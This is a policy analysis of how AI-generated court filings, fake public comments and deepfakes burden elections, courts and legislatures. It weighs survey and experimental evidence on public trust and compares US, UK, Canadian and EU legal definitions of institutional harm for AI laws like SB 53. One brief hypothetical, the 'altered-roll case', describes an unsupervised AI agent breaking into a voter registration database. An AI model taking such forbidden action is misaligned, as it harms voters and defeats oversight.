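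The studies show that AI-written filings burden courts, but not that courts are failing to keep up. If courts were falling behind, fewer cases would end within a given time. Shah and Levy found that the share of self-represented cases resolved within 180 days stayed in its usual range. But their records ended in December 2025, so they could not apply that test to cases filed after about the middle of the year, when the use of AI was still growing quickly. Neither study measured state and local courts, which handle more than 90 percent of American cases. No published study has shown a court missing legal deadlines because of AI-written filings, so the clogged-court test case remains hypothetical.

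### What people without lawyers gain

Andrew Perlman points out that many people who use AI for court papers could not have hired a lawyer. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), an account from inside a Minneapolis defense firm, supports this point, even though many of the new filings the firm had to answer were legally unsound despite looking professional.

AI does not seem to help these people win more often. Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints as probably AI-written if they had unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many words typical of AI. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged complaints and 53.6 percent of the others. The flagged complaints contained more legal citations, so they looked stronger than they were. The difference in dismissals does not prove that AI made the complaints worse, because people with weak cases may be more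 likely to use it.

The number of successful cases can rise even when the success rate stays constant. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 per quarter to more than 900. A settlement usually gives the plaintiff something, though it is not always a good result. Many of these plaintiffs would presumably have received nothing if they had not filed.

The gains may not go mainly to the poor. Federal courts can waive the $405 filing fee for people who can't afford it, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. Many of the new plaintiffs could therefore pay the fee, though it is far less than a lawyer would charge.

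Defendants bear some of the cost when people sue without lawyers. Employment lawsuits of this kind rose 49 percent in 2025, according to findings by the law firm Fisher Phillips reported in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026). An employer may have to pay lawyers to answer even a claim that the court later dismisses. But a rule that treated every increase in filings as harm would protect employers and judges while harming workers with good claims, which is another reason to measure harm by counting missed deadlines instead.

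### How invented constituents distort opinion

The letters a legislator receives about a bill are a small and unrepresentative sample of public opinion, and letters from invented constituents make it even less representative. Suppose 200 real people write, and 120 of them (60 percent) support the bill. If a lobbying firm adds 600 invented letters against the bill, support appears to be only 15 percent (120 of 800).

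The legislator may then vote against a bill that most of the real writers wanted. If her staff suspect that many of the letters are fake, they may instead start to ignore the mail, and the 200 real people would lose their influence. That could happen even if the fake letters persuaded no one.

Agencies that write regulations usually have to invite public comments and respond to the important points. The comments are not votes, so in principle 10,000 copies of an argument should count no more than one. But fake comments can still bury a useful technical objection, and an agency's board members may take the volume as a sign of political opposition.

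### Millions of fake comments before modern AI

The largest known case, which did not involve a language model, dates from 2017. That year the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

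A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million fake comments in favor of repeal. It had paid marketing companies to recruit real supporters, but most of the companies used people's names and addresses without their consent. The campaign spent $4.2 million on the comments, or about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old college student who opposed repeal used simple software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names.

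The FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in December 2017. The fake comments made the comment file useless as a guide to public opinion, but they probably did not determine the result, since there were millions on each side and the commissioners voted along party lines. New York later obtained more than $4 million in penalties from marketing companies involved in the scheme, so existing law could punish some of the conduct, though only years after the decision.

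Forged comments were a problem before AI, but AI can make them harder to detect by varying their wording. Many of the 2017 comments repeated the same phrases, which helped investigators group them. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to submit 1,001 distinct comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the federal government received. In a separate test, people did no better than chance at distinguishing them from human comments. Weiss told the agency what he had done so that it could disregard them.

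### AI-written letters to state legislators

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tried a similar deception on elected officials in 2020. They sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 state legislators on subjects such as gun control, health and education. Students wrote some of the emails and OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the others, and the researchers compared how often each kind received a reply. *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) reports the results.

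Legislators answered the human letters more often, but by less than two percentage points, and on some subjects there was hardly any difference. GPT-3 was much weaker than today's models, so this disadvantage has probably disappeared.

A reply shows only that an office treated the sender as worth answering. Staff often write the replies, sometimes from a template, and the experiment did not measure whether any legislator changed an opinion or a vote. The experiment supports the part of the invented-constituents test case in which offices accept the letters as real, but not the part in which the letters defeat a bill.

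### The Southern California air-quality rule

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in the Los Angeles region, voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have discouraged the sale of gas furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2026 that the board had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules through CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI-assisted campaigning. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not sent comments.

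Three denials in a small sample do not show how many of the 20,000 comments were false, or that the comments changed the result. If many of the senders had never agreed to take part, this would be a real instance of the invented-constituents case, or something worse, because the names belonged to real people. But two members would have had to vote differently for the rules to pass, and the members had other reasons to hesitate, including the cost of new appliances. The reports show a burden on the agency and a reason to investigate, but not that its rule-making failed.

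They also don't show that using AI was itself improper. A resident who opposes the rule and lets software write the email is still a real constituent. Advocacy groups have supplied form letters for decades, and AI can help someone without a lobbyist or good English make a more specific argument than a form letter would. A ban on AI-written comments would silence some of these people and would not stop a company from submitting human-written letters under stolen names, as in 2017.

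Officials can instead check consent by contacting a random sample of the named senders. If an agency drew 400 of 20,000 comments at random and all the senders answered, it could estimate the share of false comments to within about five percentage points. In practice many real people would not answer, and invented people cannot, so the agency would also have to check whether those who did not reply exist.

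## Whether loss of public trust is a harm

An institution can do its job properly while fewer and fewer people believe it does, as in the slow-decline test case. Deciding whether this loss of trust is a harm requires separating trust from trustworthiness, which is whether the institution deserves to be trusted.

If officials lose ballots and residents find out, the loss of trust is justified, and it may lead voters to demand better officials. Residents can also lose trust because they wrongly believe that officials miscounted, and some may then stay home at the next election or refuse to accept its result. High trust can be mistaken too. Devine (2024) notes in *Does Political Trust Matter?* that political trust is high in some corrupt, undemocratic states, such as Russia.

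The argument that AI-caused loss of trust is a public harm has five premises:

1. Surveys can measure trust in an institution.
2. That trust has fallen.
3. AI caused part of the fall.
4. The institution did not deserve the fall.
5. Lower trust makes the institution work less well.

### What surveys measure

Researchers measure trust with surveys. The European Social Survey asks people to rate institutions from 0 (no trust) to 10 (complete trust), while the American and British election studies ask whether they trust the government "to do what is right". Devine found that the answer format made little difference to how closely trust was related to behavior and opinions, so these surveys probably measure something real.

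The headline percentage is less stable. *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but still exceeds Republicans'* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which 45 percent of registered voters had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence that officials would count the midterm votes accurately. The same month, ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* (2026) reported a much higher figure for confidence in a fair and accurate election. Confidence also differs between state and national counts. Before an earlier presidential election, about six in ten registered voters trusted the count in their own state, but only about half trusted the national count, according to AP-NORC's *Voters have more confidence in an accurate vote count*.

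Trust is therefore measurable, but a law that treated its loss as a harm would have to specify the survey question, the population and the institution in advance. Otherwise each side in a lawsuit could choose the poll that suited it.

### Falling confidence, but not for everyone

Americans' confidence in elections was falling before generative AI became widely available. In Gallup's polls, it dropped from 75 percent in 2006 to 59 percent in 2020, according to NY1's *Poll 6 in 10 Americans trust election integrity* (2022). The Pew Research Center found that 59 percent expected an accurate and fair election in 2020, 64 percent in 2022, 61 percent in 2024 and 55 percent in 2026, according to Baptist News Global.

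Other countries show a similar long decline. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,377 surveys from 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. It found that trust in representative institutions such as parliaments had generally fallen in recent decades, while trust in institutions that carry out laws and policies had held steady or risen.

The AP-NORC Center's October 2026 poll shows how much the American trend depends on party. The table gives the share of registered voters with a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the count.

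| Registered voters | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 45% |
| Democrats | 75% | 55% |
| Independents | 34% | 34% |
| Republicans | 26% | 38% |

The 2026 poll included 925 registered voters. If the 2022 sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a difference of four or five points, so the overall fall is barely detectable. The changes among Democrats and Republicans are too large to attribute to chance, and they go in opposite directions. Swenson and Sanders link them to Donald Trump's return to the presidency and his efforts to expand federal authority over elections. A Democrat they interviewed feared he would interfere, while a Republican expected him to deter fraud.

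Majorities of both parties also called AI-generated election misinformation a major problem. This worry doesn't show that the misinformation lowered their confidence, and AI can't easily explain why Republicans became more confident. AI might have lowered everyone's confidence a little while politics had larger effects, but polls from two dates can't separate these causes.

There is less evidence about courts. In the same poll, only 17 percent of voters were extremely or very confident that the Supreme Court would handle a midterm case in a fair and nonpartisan way. The poll measured confidence at a single point in time, and nothing in it connects the result with AI.

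### Fake recordings, and real ones that politicians call fake

Experiments can isolate the effect of AI because researchers randomly assign what people see. So far they have mostly tested trust in politicians and news rather than in election offices or courts. In a 2020 experiment with 5,724 people, political deepfakes were no more deceptive than other fake news, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. Deepfakes have become far more convincing since then, but even in more recent American and Dutch experiments, which PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes, most of the damage to the politicians shown faded within a week.

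Politicians can also seek the liar's dividend by dismissing evidence of real misconduct as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four politicians said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version of the statement emphasized how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents.

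Among people who had read about the incident, the two versions of the false claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). In the first experiment, the share of readers who opposed the politician fell from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent. The false claim was less effective against video, raising support in only one of four tests. In that test, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

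Participants who saw the false claim trusted the media no less than those who saw no response. The remaining experiment compared the claim with an apology and a plain denial. Trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the claim than after the apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that journalists got the story right. The claim won more support than the apology but not significantly more than the denial, so a politician may gain about as much from falsely denying a story as from falsely calling it fake.

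People may have become more willing to doubt video. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment from early 2024 in which 182 people in Germany, most of them students, watched genuine footage of one of two American politicians slurring their speech. Participants who then read a claim that the video was a deepfake rated the two politicians' leadership at 4.4 and 4.1 out of 7, while those who read an apology rated both at 3.0. Because an apology concedes the misconduct, this comparison probably exaggerates how much the lie would help a politician compared with staying silent. Trust in the media again did not differ significantly between the groups.

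These results are a problem for a law that measures harm by lost trust. A politician who escapes blame for something he did makes it harder for voters to hold him to account, yet trust in the media barely changes and support for him rises.

### Warnings that make people doubt real news

Honest warnings about AI can also lower trust. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) describes two online experiments in which some participants were warned about deepfakes. The warnings did not help people spot manipulated videos, but made them more likely to think that the videos they watched were fake, even when they were real.

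Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, found something similar among 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. Some watched a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and an image generator to make political disinformation. Everyone then judged eight news items, four genuine and four AI-made. People who had watched the video had 16 percent higher odds of calling an item fake than people who had watched no video, which is roughly four more "fake" answers in every hundred. They were more doubtful of both genuine and AI-made items, and no better at telling them apart. The effect is small, though, and the groups did not differ significantly on a separate index of people's general tendency to answer "fake".

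*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. In February and March 2025, the experiment gave 17,199 people, nearly all subscribers, one of two picture quizzes. One group had to tell AI-generated images from real photographs and got only 28 percent of the answers right. The other had to name the countries where photographs were taken. The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in news outlets, including the newspaper itself, and social media by about 0.05.

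Yet readers who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site 2.5 percent more often over the next three days and were about one percentage point more likely to still subscribe five months later. The researchers suggest a careful newspaper becomes more valuable when the alternatives get worse faster than it does. A year later, a survey of a different group of 1,683 people found no remaining effect on concern about misinformation.

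Warnings do not always backfire. In The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher described a study in which written information and interactive games both helped people recognize political deepfakes. Media-literacy warnings had almost no measurable effect in the American and Dutch experiments.

Still, it would be strange for a law to count as harm every fall in trust to which a model contributed, because that would include distrust caused by honest warnings about AI fakes. In the riot test case, the county clerk would presumably go on television to explain that AI had made the video of workers shredding ballots. That warning might lead some viewers who had never seen the video to doubt genuine footage of the count.

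Incident reports raise the same difficulty. If a model deceived voters and few people noticed, reporting it publicly could lower trust more than the deception itself did. A developer or an election office would then have a reason not to report it, which would defeat the purpose of a transparency law. The legislature could exclude losses of trust caused by truthful statements, but the exclusion would be hard to apply because someone who has stopped trusting the count may not know whether a false video or a true warning changed her mind.

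### When distrust is justified

A loss of trust can be reasonable even if AI caused it. Suppose that 1 in 100 online videos of ballot counting is fake, and AI raises this to 30 in 100. A viewer who cannot tell which videos are fake should lower her confidence that any one of them is genuine from 99 to 70 percent. She will now doubt many genuine videos, but she is responding correctly to what she knows. If she then concludes that officials are miscounting ballots, she is making a separate mistake, because fake videos are not evidence of a miscount.

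Officials can show that this second belief is mistaken by auditing or recounting the ballots, but not by surveying public trust. Democrats and Republicans were 49 points apart in their confidence in the 2022 midterms, so at least one group's confidence was a poor guide to how well officials would count the votes.

Courts would find many real cases harder than the slow-decline case, which assumes that the vote counts are accurate. To decide whether Democrats' loss of confidence before the 2026 midterms was unwarranted, a judge would have to decide whether their fears of presidential interference were reasonable. Will Jennings, a political scientist who worked on the study of 143 countries, suggests in the University of Southampton's *Democracy in crisis* (2025) that if citizens distrust the way democratic politics works, perhaps the politics should change. The problem is worse for trust in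 courts, because there is no equivalent of a recount to check whether a judgment was correct.

### What distrust does to an institution

Lower political trust is weakly associated with lower voter turnout. Devine combined 61 studies of the consequences of political trust, with more than 3.6 million observations. After controlling for other factors, the correlation between trust and turnout was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so trust accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in turnout that those factors leave unexplained. Trust's correlation with attitudes and behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic, such as following public health rules, was about twice as strong.

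Most of this evidence is correlational too. About 77 percent of the data came from surveys that questioned people only once, and only 6 percent from experiments. Trust may make people more likely to vote, but voting may also increase their trust. People can also take part in an election they distrust. An Illinois Democrat told Swenson and Sanders that his trust was at an all-time low but that he would vote anyway.

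Refusal to accept a result is rarer and more dangerous. Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 presidential election, and in January 2021 his supporters stormed the Capitol, interrupting Congress as it certified the result. False beliefs about a vote count can therefore stop an institution from working, and in that case they did so without generative AI. An average trust score would not have predicted the attack, because the same score could reflect mild distrust among many people or a willingness among a few to break into a building. Distrust harms an institution when people stay home or obstruct its work, and a law could count those acts directly.

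### Trust as an aggravating factor

Loss of public trust would be a bad way to define harm in an AI law, even though some statutes already list public confidence among the things they protect. The experiments give little basis for estimating how much AI has lowered trust in elections or courts, and a court would have to decide whether the public was right to be suspicious.

Loss of public trust is weak evidence that an institution has stopped working, since large groups of voters disagree widely about whether to trust the same count. A sudden fall in trust in one county, just after a false video spread there, would be a good reason to investigate. To establish harm, investigators would still have to find missing ballots, voters who stayed away or a late certification.

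Loss of trust works better as an aggravating factor, which makes a proven wrong more serious. In the wrong-date case, the state would first prove that the calls kept people from voting. It could then show that the scheme also made residents doubt an accurate count, ideally by comparing them with residents of similar places that received no calls. A flawed survey might then affect the size of a penalty, but not whether anyone was liable. Any loss of trust caused by honest warnings would also be less of a problem, because it is fair to blame the deceiver for the effects of warnings that the deception made necessary. Under a reporting law such as SB 53, the same evidence could raise an incident's severity level.

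This approach leaves the slow decline outside the law, because only trust gets worse in that case. This omission matters because if most residents wrongly believe that officials rig the count, a losing candidate will find it easier to reject the next result, even if nobody has stopped voting yet. A state can still track the decline with regular surveys and respond with audits that the public can watch, without making an AI developer legally responsible for what residents believe.

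## Laws that define harm to institutions without counting deaths or dollars

Some criminal, security and technology laws already describe harm to public institutions without requiring deaths or a minimum financial loss. Legislators could borrow from them to add elections, courts and legislatures to an AI law. These laws differ mainly in what someone has to find before they apply. A jury may have to find that defendants meant to deceive the government, while an official may have to judge how badly an incident could damage an election. Under European AI law, a developer has to estimate risks before any harm occurs.

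### Obstructing a government function by deceit

American federal law makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire "to defraud the United States". In 1910 the Supreme Court heard a case about a government statistician who had allegedly leaked and falsified cotton crop reports to help speculators. The Court rejected one defendant's argument that a fraud on the government had to cost it money, and held that a conspiracy to obstruct the lawful function of any department was enough. It said such schemes would also lower the department's standing with the public, but it did not make lost standing part of the crime.

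The U.S. Supreme Court set the limits of the offense in *Hammerschmidt et al. v. United States* (1924). Thirteen people had conspired to distribute handbills urging men to refuse to register for military service. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that defrauding the government includes obstructing one of its functions "by deceit, craft or trickery, or at least by means that are dishonest". The Court regarded the handbills as open defiance rather than fraud, so it threw out the indictment.

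According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual*, prosecutors must prove an agreement, criminal intent and an overt act, meaning a step toward carrying out the plan. They do not have to prove that the plan worked.

Special Counsel Robert Mueller used this offense in February 2018 against 13 Russians and three companies, including the Internet Research Agency, whose staff had posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 election campaign. The indictment charged them with obstructing the Federal Election Commission, the Justice Department and the State Department, which enforce rules on foreign involvement in American politics. It did not allege that the posts had changed the election result, so prosecutors did not have to count changed votes. But this approach defines the harm narrowly, as obstruction of the agencies' regulation of foreign activity, and the voters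 who read the posts were not the victims of that charge. A judge allowed the charge to stand, but prosecutors dropped the case before trial against the only defendants who had appeared in court.

A 2023 indictment charged Donald Trump with conspiring to use deceit to obstruct a government function: the collection, counting and certification of the 2020 presidential election results. Prosecutors dropped the case after he won the 2024 election.

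SB 53 or the RAISE Act could be amended to cover obstructing an institution's lawful functions by dishonest means, a test taken from a federal offense. The test would distinguish a lobbying firm that invents 12,000 constituents from one that persuades 12,000 real people to write to their legislators. A state would have to name the institutions it wants to protect, because the federal offense covers federal functions and most election offices are local.

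Catastrophic-risk laws should not copy conspiracy law's requirement of an agreement. A campaign worker who uses a model to deceive voters has no human partner, and a model is not a person who can join a criminal conspiracy. In a 2016 case that did not involve AI, Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him under a different conspiracy law, which protects people's exercise of their rights. An appeals court reversed the conviction in 2025 because the evidence did not show that he had knowingly joined an agreement.

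Intent is harder to assess after an incident than before one. A developer can assess in advance whether its model would help someone who intends to deceive an election office, just as it assesses whether the model would help someone who intends to build a weapon. It does not need to share the intent or know who the person is. After an incident, the developer has at most 15 days to report under either law. Investigators may need months to establish what a customer intended, so a reporting duty that depended on proof of intent would often produce no report.

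### Foreign interference and false voting information

Britain's *National Security Act 2023* lists effects on public life that can form part of a crime. The list of "interference effects" includes:

- affecting anyone's exercise of public functions;
- interfering with whether or how people use public services;
- interfering with whether or how they take part in political processes, including elections and referendums;
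- interfering with whether or how they take part in legal processes.

An effect can concern one election or elections in general, so discouraging people from ever voting could qualify. These words would cover most of the harms in the six test cases, even if no institution stopped working. They would also cover much of ordinary politics. An honest letter to a minister, for example, may affect how she exercises her public functions.

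The offense's other requirements narrow its scope. According to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2024), who examines how these laws operate, it requires all three of prohibited conduct, a connection to a foreign power and an intended interference effect. Prohibited conduct includes coercion, such as threatening someone's property or reputation, and misrepresentation, such as lying about who one is or presenting true facts in a misleading way. Under the act's section on foreign interference, recklessness about the effect can replace intent. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison.

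Recklessness would be a useful addition to an American test. In the altered-roll case, the consultant may not have wanted his agent to break into a registration database, but leaving the agent unsupervised could be reckless if he knew the danger.

The foreign-power requirement would exclude all six test cases, because nothing in them links the people involved to a foreign government. It would also make reporting difficult, because a developer may see only an account name and a payment card. But removing the requirement alone would bring a large amount of domestic political activity under the law.

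Canada has a narrower alternative. The Government of Canada's *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026), a summary of the bill as introduced, describes a ban on knowingly spreading false or misleading information about election activities or the voting process. The ban applies only to people who intend to disrupt the election or affect its results, and it excludes sincere mistakes, satire and parody. The bill also prohibited tampering with computer systems to disrupt an election, extended an existing impersonation offense to realistic deepfakes and applied several of these rules to conduct outside the country. Parliament passed the bill in June. The summary in the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Canada Elections Act* (2026) lists new or modified prohibitions on false election information and unauthorized computer use.

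The voice clone in the wrong-date case fits the Canadian description well. The campaign worker knows that voting has not moved to Wednesday, and prosecutors would not have to count how many people stayed home. An American state could describe a developer's risk in similar terms, without requiring a foreign actor. The First Amendment protects much false political speech, so such a clause would be safest if it covered only knowing lies about when, where and how to vote.

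### Incidents that officials judge

Some laws leave the judgment to an official instead of a jury. The Obama administration's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defined a "significant cyber incident" as an incident, or a group of related incidents, likely to cause "demonstrable harm" to any of several interests, including national security, the economy, civil liberties and the "public confidence" of the American people. According to SecurityWeek, the government also adopted a severity scale from zero to five. An incident reaches level three when it is likely to have a demonstrable impact, and level four when the likely impact is significant.

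In 2021 Congress put almost the same definition into the U.S. Code. The Secretary of Homeland Security may declare a significant incident if one has occurred or is imminent and the government's other resources are probably insufficient. A declaration gives the response access to a special fund and lasts up to 120 days, though the secretary can renew it. The secretary must publish it within 72 hours, without naming any affected person or private company. A separate law on reporting cyber incidents defines a significant cyber incident using the same list of interests, and again the secretary decides whether an incident qualifies.

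These provisions show that a law can mention public confidence without requiring a court to measure it. The secretary's prediction mainly makes more help available. A mistaken prediction would waste money, but nobody would be fined for it. If the same words determined whether a developer had broken the law, a court would have to measure public confidence, and the difficulties with trust surveys would return.

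The definition also applies only to cyber incidents, meaning events that threaten computers, networks or the information on them. An altered voter roll would qualify if the likely harm were serious enough, but a phone call giving the wrong election date would not, even if it reached more voters.

Canada has an official test designed for elections. Under the Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections (CRTE)*, a panel can warn the public about a threat during a general election campaign. It consists of five senior officials and, if the government can find a suitable person, one member from outside government. The panel acts by consensus and considers:

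- how far the incident undermines Canadians' ability to have a free and fair election;
- whether it could undermine the election's legitimacy and trust in its outcome;
- how confident officials are in the intelligence.

The Government of Canada's *Key Considerations for Panel Decisions* adds practical factors, such as the incident's reach, whether anyone has debunked the false information and how close election day is. Whether officials can attribute the incident to a source is only one factor, so the panel could warn voters about a fake recording before anyone knew who had made it or which model they had used.

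None of the factors has a numerical threshold. According to the Government of Canada's *Keeping Canada’s Election Free and Fair*, the threshold for a public announcement is "intentionally high", partly because a warning might itself influence the election. CIGI's *Ottawa’s Election Security Fix Is Too Little, Too Late* notes that officials issued no warnings under the previous system in the 2019, 2021 or 2025 federal elections. It is hard to know whether this was because the threats were too small or the threshold was too high.

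Under the previous system, either a single incident or an accumulation of incidents could meet the threshold, according to the Government of Canada's *Critical Election Incident Public Protocol*. SB 53 has no equivalent provision. The new directive also refers to "incident(s)", so the panel can presumably still consider several false stories together. American legislators could borrow that wording.

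A state office that receives AI incident reports could use the Canadian factors to decide when to alert election officials or the public. The factors would be much less suitable for deciding when a developer must report, because a company cannot easily predict whether six people will agree that an incident threatens a free and fair election, and it would face penalties if it guessed wrong. Canada's panel also consists mostly of career officials, whereas many American election officials belong to a political party.

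### Risks that European developers must assess

Article 1 of the European Union's AI Act, in the copy held by the Emerging Technology Observatory, names democracy and the rule of law among the interests the act protects. The act's duties on "systemic risk" apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

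*Article 3* of the EU AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the European market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that other companies build on the models.

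Under Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, systemic risks include negative effects on "democratic processes" and disinformation that threatens democratic values. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create a duty. Still, this one makes it hard for a developer to argue that the definition excludes elections altogether.

The first condition resembles the "marginal risk" principle that influenced SB 53, but the European law applies it without also requiring casualties or property damage. This weakens the argument that a law limited to new dangers has to leave out harm to institutions.

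The drawback is that "significant" is vague. The definition gives no number, so a developer could conclude that 9,000 bad motions in one county court have no significant impact on the European market. SB 53 could use the definition to describe what companies should consider, since the law already relies on developers to write their own assessments. But a regulator would find it harder to prove that a company had wrongly judged a risk insignificant.

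### Harmful manipulation and the Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a more detailed way to comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behavior through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The targets can be large populations or people who make important decisions, so they can include legislators and judges as well as voters.

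The treatment of other risks is less certain. Companies must list possible systemic risks from broader types, which include harm to democratic processes (ALLAI, 2025). The wrong date and the invented constituents fit under manipulation, and the altered roll fits under cyberattacks. The clogged court fits none of the four mandatory categories, because the people filing motions are not trying to manipulate anyone, so a company would have to identify that risk itself.

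That difference was controversial while the Code was being drafted. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act wrote to the Commission to object that the third draft had suddenly made assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary". The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the final version's references to democratic processes and harmful manipulation, but noted that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not explicitly address the use of AI to influence elections.

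Companies and officials are still working out what the manipulation category requires. At its third meeting, the Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A test that measures only how far a model changes people's opinions cannot distinguish manipulation from honest argument.

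The category would still be the easiest European provision to add to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It doesn't require a foreign actor or proof that anyone intended harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, so they have agreed to make this kind of assessment in Europe. A state could require them to publish a summary of that assessment.

### Rules that depend on a product's purpose or size

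The AI Act has a separate category for "high-risk" systems, which includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies, including in instructions and advertising. The European Partnership for Democracy warns that this definition could exclude tools for political targeting or making deepfakes, because a tool with many uses may have no provable political purpose. For example, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can say that it is for writing and research, even if thousands of customers use it to deceive voters.

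The EU has also postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. An American law that depended on intended purpose would miss most of the test cases, so SB 53's reference to "foreseeable" risks is a better starting point.

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, regulates the platforms where false material spreads. Article 34 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, including any actual or foreseeable negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". The harm can come from the service's design, how its algorithms work, or how people use and misuse it.

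In December 2024, after a Romanian court annulled a presidential vote, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced risks to elections. The investigation concerned TikTok's precautions, so the Commission did not first have to prove that the platform had decided the election.

That approach suits SB 53, which also regulates precautions. But platforms can usually see how many accounts received a false post and how quickly it spread. A model developer may see only the request to write the post, and may not see even that if someone runs an open-weight model privately. A duty to assess risks before release would therefore be easier to apply to model developers than a duty to monitor each election afterwards.

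### What Europe requires companies to report

European law covers democratic processes when developers assess risks, but not clearly when they report harm. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a "serious incident" must lead to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
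- serious harm to property or the environment.

A spoiled election might count as a breach of fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to vote in European Parliament elections and, for EU citizens living in another member country, in local elections, but it contains no general right to vote in national elections. A court that misses its deadlines might violate the Charter's right to a hearing within a reasonable time, although the Charter binds national authorities only when they apply EU law. A developer would need a lawyer to decide whether it had to report either one.

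The infrastructure clause is no clearer. The AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a directive that excludes courts and parliaments from its category of public administration bodies. Even if a voter database qualified, the developer could argue that the disruption was reversible because officials could restore the database from a backup. Restoring it after election day would not give a vote to people who had been turned away.

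It is also unclear whether deliberate misuse counts as an "incident". In draft guidance on serious incidents, the European Commission (2025) noted that the AI Act does not define the word and described an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. A voice-cloning model that produces the recording its user requested has not deviated from its normal performance.

The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for signatories, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Once a company learns of its model's involvement, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. It must report if its model led to the harm "directly or indirectly", or if it suspects with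 reasonable likelihood that the model did. It must then update an unresolved report at least every four weeks.

This procedure would help with institutional harm, whose causes can take a long time to establish. A developer could report that someone had used its model to alter a voter roll, then add the number of affected voters once the county had counted them. But better deadlines and updates would not be enough without a category that clearly included elections and courts.

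The AI Act also defines a "widespread infringement", partly by how many EU countries it affects, and refers to "harm to the collective interests of individuals" rather than a number of injuries. An American state could similarly count affected counties or courts. However, the European definition covers only acts that already violate EU law.

### A treaty and a Senate bill

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 5 requires countries to adopt or maintain measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes. It mentions judicial independence, access to justice and people's ability to form opinions freely. In the clogged-court case, a court that cannot hear cases could reduce access to justice, but so could a ban on AI help for people without lawyers.

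The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it. Too few had done so by the end of 2025. The United States signed in 2024, but signing alone does not bind a country to carry out Article 5. Even if the treaty were in force, its duties would fall on governments, which would have to decide what to require of developers. Article 5 lists functions worth protecting but sets no threshold that SB 53 could copy.

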